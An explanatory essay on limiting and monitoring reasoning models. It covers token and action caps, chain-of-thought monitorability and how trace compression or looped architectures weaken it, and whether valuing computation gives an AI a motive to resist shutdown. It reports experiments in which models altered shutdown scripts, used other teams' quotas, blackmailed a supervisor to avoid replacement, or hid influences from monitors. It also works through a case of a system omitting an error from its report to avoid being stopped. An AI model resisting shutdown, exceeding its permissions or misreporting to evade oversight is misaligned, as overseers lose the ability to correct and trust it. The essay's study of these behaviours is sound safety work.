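A program that stops a model for thinking too long also has to measure the thinking while it happens. Anthropic reports how many tokens Claude spent on thinking, but when a response arrives in pieces, this count comes only with the last one. To interrupt hidden thinking partway through, the program would have to rely on elapsed time.

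### What a cap can cut off

A cap that is large enough for an answer without thinking is often too small when Claude thinks. Claude is more likely to reach the cap at high effort and above. Anthropic advises developers to raise the cap if the unfinished responses needed the reasoning, and to lower the effort if they didn't. Amazon Web Services, which also sells access to Claude, says in *Adaptive thinking* that telling Claude to think less may reduce quality on tasks that benefit from reasoning.

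A skipped check is harder to notice than a cut-off answer, because a cut-off response includes a code showing that it reached the token limit. Suppose the model needs 9,000 tokens to find the payroll fault, 4,000 to write a repair and 5,000 to test it, but the company allows 16,000 for the whole job. A model that isn't given the limit will run out of tokens three-fifths of the way through the test, but one that is given it may skip the test and finish within the limit, with no sign that a step is missing.

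Checks are especially vulnerable to a token limit because they usually come last. The company could reserve 5,000 tokens for the test and let the model use only 11,000 for everything else. The model would then run out of tokens before it finished the repair. If it was working on a copy, the payroll program would stay unchanged, which is better than running an untested repair.

### Limits on tokens, time, money and actions

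Tokens are only one of the things a company can limit, and each limit leaves something open.

| Limit on | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | How much text the model writes | What the text does; a command that deletes a table can be very short |
| Time | How long people wait, and how long an agent can act before someone looks | How much happens in that time; ten copies can do 100 minutes of work in ten minutes |
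| Money | The bill | Cheap actions that do expensive damage, and charges that appear after the work is done |
| Actions | Which changes an agent can make, and how many | The cost of thinking, and harmful uses of a permitted action |

A spending limit also loosens as prices fall, because the same $20 buys more computation. Limiting the number of actions isn't enough either, because one deletion can remove a single record or the whole table. A better limit would allow changes to no more than ten records, or only to a test copy. For the payroll repair, the company might allow 640,000 tokens, one hour and $60, and ban deletions outside the test copy. Of these limits, only the ban on deletions directly protects the old records.

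### Who can read the reasoning

These limits restrict what a model can do but don't show why it did something. To find out why, an overseer can try reading the model's reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought. Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell from a system's reasoning and actions what it is doing and why.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates two properties that a useful trace needs. Legibility is whether a person can read and follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning the model needed for its output. If a model wrote two clear sentences and then produced a complicated repair, its trace would have good legibility and poor coverage.

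When Claude decides not to think about a request, there is no trace to read, so an administrator who investigates a deletion may find only the command. An empty trace can also mean that Anthropic has withheld the text. The token count distinguishes the two cases because it includes hidden thinking. In one example from Anthropic's documentation, thinking accounts for 312 of 348 output tokens, and the developer pays for all of them even if the thinking is hidden.

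Developers who use Claude never see its raw reasoning. Anthropic returns a summary or, by default on many models, an empty field. It returns the reasoning itself in encrypted "thinking blocks", which developers send back to Claude unread in the next request. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares several companies' controls, reports that OpenAI provides summaries and token counts instead of raw traces, while Google's Agent Studio displays the thinking process beside the response.

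Hiding the reasoning makes it harder for a competitor to train a smaller model on it. But the administrator whose records are at risk must then rely on a summary, which may leave out the sentence that explains the deletion. Anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can read its full reasoning trace.

The companies can read what they hide from customers. OpenAI monitors complete runs of GPT-6 Astra inside the company, including the traces, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI has also added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools.

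Outside evaluators sometimes get access too. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and reading their traces was one of the only ways to work out what had happened, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*).

### Is longer reasoning easier to monitor?

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations called readable traces a "new and fragile" opportunity for AI safety and proposed preserving them in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). In a talk that November, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak gave two reasons why traces are useful (Korbak, 2025). Current language models have to write out intermediate steps on difficult tasks, because they can do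 only limited computation before each token. They also struggle to keep information out of their traces, even when told to.

Korbak listed four threats to monitoring a model's chain of thought. Models could drift away from readable English, training could put pressure on the trace either directly or indirectly, and developers could move the reasoning into internal numbers that people can't read. In the post announcing *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the researchers also warned that monitoring might not work for a superintelligent system, even one that still reasoned in English.

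OpenAI has measured how monitorability changes with effort. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments, which fall into three types:

- In an intervention test, researchers change the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- In a process test, experts list the possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
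- In an outcome test, researchers can reliably detect something about the result, such as cheating on a programming task, and the monitor has to predict it.

The monitor is another language model. Its score is roughly the share of cases it catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent and clears 80 per cent scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none of the innocent cases.

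Models that thought for longer were generally easier to monitor. In almost every setting, monitoring worked much better when it included the reasoning trace than when it covered only actions and answers. Two large reinforcement learning runs did little damage to monitorability, though OpenAI cautions that much larger runs might do more.

A long trace isn't necessarily easy to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that monitorability was consistently lower on harder tasks, and that allowing longer contexts in training may reduce the gains in monitorability even when it improves performance. These results are compatible with OpenAI's. More effort on the same problem can lead a model to write out more of its reasoning, but a trace that is long because the problem is hard may still be difficult to follow.

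The newest models also differ from the ones OpenAI tested in 2025. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the decrease appears across most output lengths, so shorter responses alone can't explain it.

### The pressure for shorter traces

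Companies have a strong financial reason to shorten traces. At $50 per million tokens, a trace of 10,000 tokens costs 50 cents. Cutting it by 70 per cent saves 35 cents, or $350,000 over a million requests.

When a model is rewarded for short, correct responses, the words an overseer needs may be among the first it drops. Suppose a model recommends a repair because the user seems to prefer it. Writing "I'm choosing this because the user wants it" makes the reasoning trace more honest but doesn't make the answer more correct, so the reward favours leaving the sentence out. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body for AI developers, warns that commercial pressure could leave people unable to follow a model's reasoning by reading its trace.

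Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested whether this happens. They trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, using three methods:

| Method | How it shortens reasoning |
|---|---|
| ThinkPrune | Cuts off every attempt at a fixed length and rewards it only if it already contains the correct answer |
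| L1 | States a target length in the request and penalises any difference from it |
| Group length penalty | Favours correct attempts that are shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem |

They tested L1 at targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which gave five settings for each model and 15 in all.

In one test, the model helped a user make a decision after seeing information about the user's views, such as emails or browsing history. A monitor that read only the trace had to tell whether those views had changed the answer. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even with traces up to 70 per cent shorter. The shortest traces still began by summarising the user's views and relating the answer to them.

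The other monitoring test used 150 medical questions, each with an added sentence that favoured a wrong answer, for example by claiming that most colleagues believed it. Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. But at L1's target of 512 tokens, the scores of all three models fell by more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The added sentence's influence became hard to see in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the sentence. The monitor judged that the model had ignored it in 40 per cent of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6 per cent before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the sentence but presented it as agreeing with a medical argument. It did this in 37 per cent of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 11 per cent. A phrase such as "colleagues correctly identify" gives a monitor little evidence that the colleagues'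 opinion decided the answer.

The loss of monitorability depended more on how much training had shortened a model's usual traces than on their absolute length. Olmo3-7B at the 512-token target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 compared with 0.83. A company therefore has to compare each model with its earlier version, because requiring a minimum number of tokens can't ensure monitorability.

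Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured faithfulness, by testing whether the trace helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions:

gain = (accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If reading the trace raises the accuracy of these predictions from 70 to 80 per cent, the gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or a third of the possible improvement. The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, mainly because the models had become less consistent. For example, Olmo3-7B originally predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and for almost nobody else. After training with L1's 1,000-token target, its trace was still readable and it still named glucose as the main factor. But the trace had become a poorer guide to the model's next answer, because the model now predicted diabetes for only 91 per cent of those patients and for about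 a quarter of people with normal levels.

Shortening the traces didn't always have this effect. The group length penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65 per cent and raised the gain from 29.8 to 33.1 per cent.

Luc Feron and a co-author found a clearer benefit in *Side effects of length penalty in RL*. They gave models 5,000 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. After training with a length penalty, the models were more likely to write that they had relied on the hint. The difference remained between traces of the same length, so shorter traces don't fully explain it.

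But the result depends on the definition of honesty. Feron and his co-author counted a trace as honest only if it used the hint as a reason, whereas an earlier study that found the opposite counted any mention of the hint. The pair also couldn't shorten the traces further without damaging the model's abilities, so they may not have reached the level of compression where Lewis-Lim and colleagues saw the largest losses.

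They did find more shortcuts. One task was to count the spelling mistakes in a long text that contained only one. The original model checked each word and was right 94 per cent of the time. The trained model was right 84 per cent of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked whole paragraphs at once. With 100 runs per model, the drop is suggestive but not conclusive. When told to work step by step, the trained model went back to checking each word.

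Two other experiments summarised by Lewis-Lim and colleagues also disagree. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that penalising the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability, though the models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that a length penalty did reduce monitorability in simple artificial tasks. Moderate shortening therefore seems compatible with monitoring, but heavy shortening is risky. The evidence is much weaker for agents, because Lewis-Lim and colleagues didn't test complex tasks with tools.

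A company can also use more computation to get more readable reasoning. OpenAI found that a smaller model at higher effort could roughly match a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor. It calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax". Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 2,000 tokens, while one with 20 billion writes 20,000 tokens to do almost as well. By the rule of two operations per parameter per token, the smaller model uses 800 trillion operations instead of 400 trillion, but gives the monitor ten times as much text. OpenAI trained each model in its comparison only once, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

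It takes less compute to inspect only suspicious cases in depth. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions about their behaviour and let the monitor read the reasoning behind their replies. This improved monitoring, especially when the model had used little reasoning effort on its first answer. Reading only the replies helped less, because the reasoning contained information that the replies left out. The monitor can also reason for longer, which helped more when it could see the original reasoning trace.

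### Computation that leaves no text

Some models can do more computation without writing more tokens. A looped, or recurrent-depth, model passes its internal numbers through the same group of layers several times before producing the next token. Each pass can continue the reasoning, but none of the intermediate results become text. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power.

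The number of passes can be fixed or variable. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small published model, runs its 22 layers exactly twice, which Raschka compares to having 44 layers without storing a second set of parameters. In a variable design, the model could do more passes for a difficult token and fewer for an easy one, as Graves's network learned to do in 2016. It would then decide how much to compute without producing any text that records the decision.

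OpenAI uses looping in part of GPT-6 Astra. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and other researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it had not yet published the details, so outsiders couldn't tell how many passes the model makes or whether the number varies.

A model that loops a small, fixed number of times is not obviously harder to monitor than a deeper ordinary network. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model used once, since both do the same number of steps per token. This is a good reply to the claim that any looping makes a model impossible to monitor, but it doesn't apply to a model that can loop hundreds of times.

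Several critics were more worried about what other companies would do next. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and called for an industry standard with technical specifications. Pachocki agreed that monitoring could become harder, but expected this to happen for reasons unrelated to architecture.

Variable looping would also weaken token limits. If a model could choose anywhere from 1 to 32 passes for each token, its looped layers could do 32 times as much computation for one 16,000-token response as for another. A bill based on token count would be the same for both. To limit computation, the operator would also have to record the number of passes and cap the total.

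## Whether valuing computation gives a system reason to resist being stopped

Stopping a system ends computations that it may value, so it may have a reason to avoid being stopped. The best-known argument of this kind is in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro presented in 2008. He predicted that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies.

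*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a presentation, gives the example of a robot built to play chess. If someone turns it off, it plays no more games, so being turned off is among the worst outcomes by its own standard. The robot would also try to take over other machines, because more resources help with almost any goal.

Applied to metareasoning, the argument has three premises:

1. A system chooses its computations and actions by their expected value.
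2. More computation usually improves its results.
3. Being stopped ends computations that it values.

It follows that the system has some reason to gain computing resources and avoid interruption. To have this reason, it only has to work out that it can't finish the payroll repair once it is switched off, which doesn't require fear. The argument does not show how strong this reason is, or whether other reasons outweigh it.

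### How much more computation is worth

Extra computation is usually worth less the more a system already has. In the earlier performance profile example, a perfect answer was worth 100 and each second of delay subtracted 1. The table shows what the same program could achieve on faster machines.

| Speed of machine | Best stopping time | Value of stopping then | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
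| Original | 23 seconds | 67 | |
| 2 times | 15 seconds | 80 | 13 |
| 4 times | 9 seconds | 88 | 8 |
| 8 times | 5 seconds | 93 | 5 |

The value can't exceed 100, so even unlimited computing power would add at most 33. If the system had to give up 10 for each doubling, it would double its speed only once.

But this limit applies to a single task. The chess robot can always play another game, and a system with 1,000 such tasks would gain 13 on each from the first doubling. The limit also matters only if the system counts all the losses it causes by taking computing resources. If it uses another department's computers and ignores that department's loss, even a gain of 5 is enough reason to take them. Some goals remove the motive. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of a system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

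The loss from being stopped also depends on the task. With the profile above, an interruption after 5 seconds loses 33 of the 67 points the system could have gained, while one after 20 seconds loses less than 1. If a task is worthless until finished, the loss grows as the system nears completion. For a repair that is worth 90, takes 23 seconds and falls in value by 1 for each second of delay, continuing is worth 67 at the start and 89 when one second remains.

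### Habits instead of calculations

A language model may follow stopping habits from training rather than choose its computations by expected value, just as a bounded-optimal program can follow rules its designer worked out in advance. When developers train a model on mathematics problems, its attempts at a problem have the same computing resources available. The model never scores higher by obtaining a second machine or ignoring a stop order, so this training gives it no practice at either.

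Training agents on longer tasks could be different. If an agent finishes a job by using someone else's computing quota, and the reward depends only on finishing, training will reinforce the behaviour even if the agent never calculates what the quota is worth.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested how often current models take such shortcuts. They gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that was usually against the rules. For example, a model could submit a graphics-processor job under an account with a higher quota, or disable the controls that were about to shut down a machine. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

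The models took the shortcut mainly when it helped them finish. They broke the rules in 4 of 210 runs when the official procedure was open and in 37 of 210 when it was blocked. When the rules allowed the shortcut, they used it in about 8 per cent of runs if it was useful and in less than 1 per cent if it wasn't.

Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. A system that calculated expected value should have given the shortcut a higher value when more depended on the task, unless it also treated breaking the rules as more serious. The results therefore fit a learned habit of getting tasks done at least as well as they fit a calculation.

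They also provide little evidence about whether models value computation for their own use. In one of the tasks with the most violations, models moved another team's credits to keep a cloud service running. Those credits paid for the service, not for the models' own reasoning.

### Tasks that include stopping

A system loses nothing by being stopped if stopping when told is part of its task. Suppose finishing the payroll repair is worth 90 and ignoring a stop order subtracts 200. Once the order arrives, the system does better by stopping.

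Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, illustrates the point with his dog, which prefers to eat whatever it finds in the street but drops it when told to. A system can likewise prefer to continue in general but to stop if someone asks. He also points out that a system can have several goals. Staying on may help with one and conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes.

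The system could still prevent the order from being given. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the administrator will stop the repair. If the system can rule this out by omitting a worrying error from its progress report, its expected gain is 0.1 × 90 = 9. The penalty for disobedience doesn't apply, because no order was given.

Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. If the agent meets six conditions and prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press. One condition is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it interfered with the button.

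Thorstad argues that an agent that cared about people's wishes would not meet this condition. It would also treat a request to stop as evidence that continuing could do harm. He concludes that the existing arguments need much stronger assumptions to show that systems would resist shutdown when their actions threatened a catastrophe. This is a good objection to treating resistance as inevitable, but it relies on developers being able to train a system to care about people's wishes.

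Cullen and colleagues (2026) instead tried to remove the preference for running longer. They trained agents in small simulated worlds to choose at random between short and long runs, and to do as well as possible in whichever they chose. Such an agent has no reason to prolong its run, but Thorstad points out that it also forgoes useful work. If a short run earns 1 coin and a long run earns 100, the agent will earn 50.5 on average.

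### Asking a person as a computation

A system can value asking a person before it acts in the same way as any other computation. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this decision as a game between a robot and a person. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but is uncertain what that is. It has three options:

- Act immediately and bypass the person, for example by disabling its off switch.
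- Propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting immediately yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the system first asks a reliable person, who allows the action only when it is good, the average is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Asking therefore gains 4, and if asking lowers the payoff by 1, the net gain is 3.

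| System's estimate that the action is good | Act immediately | Ask | Value of asking at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | −0.8 |

A system that wrongly estimates the probability at 0.99 expects to gain only 0.2 by asking, so it acts immediately. It then averages 4 instead of the net 7 it would have got by asking. Overconfidence has removed its reason to defer, even if its goals are right.

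Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave out the cost of asking and give the benefit for any action of uncertain value U:

benefit of asking = min(E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0))

The first term, 8 in the example, is what the robot gains by waiting for the person's decision instead of switching itself off. The second, 4 in the example, is what it gains by waiting instead of acting immediately. If the person always decides correctly, neither gain can be negative, so the robot never has a reason to disable its switch. If the robot is certain what the action is worth, it gains nothing by waiting.

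People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision in a fraction e of cases, whether the action is good or bad. Asking then yields 8 − 12e. After subtracting 1 for asking, it is still worthwhile to ask if the person is wrong less than a quarter of the time. The system that puts the probability at 0.99 would ask only if the person were wrong less than 2 per cent of the time, even with nothing subtracted for asking.

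Deciding not to ask is different from disabling the switch, because the administrator can still stop the payroll model if it deletes records without asking. Disabling the switch helps the system only if it expects the person to make mistakes that lower its result. If the overconfident system estimates that the person is wrong 5 per cent of the time, leaving the decision to her lowers its expected result from 9.7 to about 9.4. It would therefore disable the switch only if the penalty for doing so were less than about 0.3.

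Making a system as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because the system would then do little useful work. In the researchers' simulations, robots produced the most value when their uncertainty matched the evidence. The more actions a robot could choose from, the more value it lost by being made to defer.

### Objections to the off-switch game

The model depends on people making good enough decisions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot can't always trust the person to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if people's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. This proof also needs assumptions. In the paper's example, the robot and the person start with the same beliefs about how likely each preference is, which the paper describes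 as unlikely in practice.

The game also has a single exchange, and the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. If the robot had another source, it might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know from that source, and then decide for itself. A payroll model, for example, could read the company's old emails to find out what the administrator would probably say.

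The most serious limitation for language models is the assumption that the robot wants what is best for the person. A system that values only a finished repair would treat the administrator's objection as an obstacle rather than as information about what to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot has no reason to wait for a person whose decision it regards as random. Training a model to express more doubt about its answers would therefore not be enough, because the model would also have to treat a stop order as evidence that it should stop.

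### Palisade's shutdown tests

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether models would let themselves be shut down in the middle of a task. They asked thirteen models to solve simple mathematics problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the models received a message that the next use of the command would shut the machine down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered further problems anyway, for example by altering the shutdown script.

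According to Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this order took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2 per cent. *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes Palisade's finding that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put their general instructions.

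Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind ran a similar test in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025). They suspected that the models were unsure whether to finish the problems or accept the shutdown. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from about 1,000 runs of each version.

| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Shutdown warning partway through the problems | 7% |
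| The same, with an instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| A clearer instruction that allowing it comes first, and how to do so | 100% |
| The clearer instruction, and notice that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No clearer instruction, but shutdown only after the task | 100% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with Palisade's, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any action other than immediate compliance as a failure, including looking at a file or trying to save work. Their clearer instructions also stopped o3 and o4-mini from resisting. Palisade's clearer instructions worked less well in both teams' tests, so small differences in wording matter.

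BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a one-week replication with Palisade's code. The model, o4-mini, resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with Palisade's 23.4 per cent. With instructions like DeepMind's, it resisted in none of 100 runs, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

Palisade's researchers, like DeepMind's, think the models were largely trying to complete the task. The two teams therefore disagree less than press coverage suggests, such as Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, which presented Palisade's study as possible evidence of a "survival drive". The remaining dispute is about what the behavior means for future systems. Below the DeepMind post, one commenter argued that a model which avoids shutdown to finish its task is doing exactly what Omohundro's argument predicts, and that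 developers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut. Someone replied that a goal from the user's message is much less worrying than a lasting goal of the model's own, because a clear instruction can override it.

### Newer models and verified stop orders

A model may ignore a stop order because it suspects that an attacker sent it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) therefore let models check a digital signature on the order. The study inserted six kinds of stop order into recorded programming work and ran 63,000 tests on seven current models. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on software repairs, 3.6 per cent on command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent on real developers' sessions.

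The researchers also ran a smaller test without signatures and another in which they hid a false stop order in a file or query result. The table shows results for four models on the command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signatures | Failed to stop, without signatures | Stopped for a false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
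| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

Some failures without signatures may therefore have been sensible caution. But in 77 per cent of them the model carried on without refusing or asking for a delay, which doesn't show why it failed to stop. Agents can also fail to stop through incompetence. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) reports that even capable web agents often continue with outdated assumptions after a user changes or withdraws a request.

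Biyani and colleagues tested only how models respond to an order, not whether the models would try to prevent one. They also blocked the models' commands, so continuing to work had no effect. In practice, an external stop can work without the model's cooperation.

### Finishing the task or valuing computation

None of these experiments shows that a model resisted because it valued further computation. They give much more support to the simpler explanation that models try to finish their tasks. In DeepMind's test, all three models accepted shutdown once they had submitted their answers, which is evidence against a general desire to keep running. But a model that valued computation only as a means to finishing its task would also accept shutdown at that point.

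Some results don't fit either explanation well. In an Anthropic experiment, each model learned from emails that a supervisor was about to replace it and was having an affair. Most models still blackmailed him when they had no assigned goal and the replacement would have had the same goals. Anthropic suspected a combination of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the test, none of which requires the model to value computation. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* also describes models that protected other models from shutdown, often without an explicit incentive.

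The closest evidence about computation comes from tests in which Biyani and colleagues ordered models to stop on the grounds that they had used 95 per cent of their token budget. When stop orders were unsigned, models ignored this one more often than any other, in 20.6 per cent of tests on software repairs and 31.1 per cent on command-line tasks. Kimi K3 responded to such an order by writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". It rationed its remaining tokens to finish the repair and did not try to obtain more.

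In another case, Kimi K3 confirmed that a stop order was genuine but asked for a delay because its repair was complete and not yet submitted. More thinking would have added little, so the request looks like an attempt to finish the task. A direct test would compare this case with one where the model has already submitted an acceptable repair but could probably improve it by thinking longer. If it resisted only before submitting, it would be trying to finish the task. If it also resisted afterwards, and more often when further thinking was likely to help, that would be evidence that it valued the computation.
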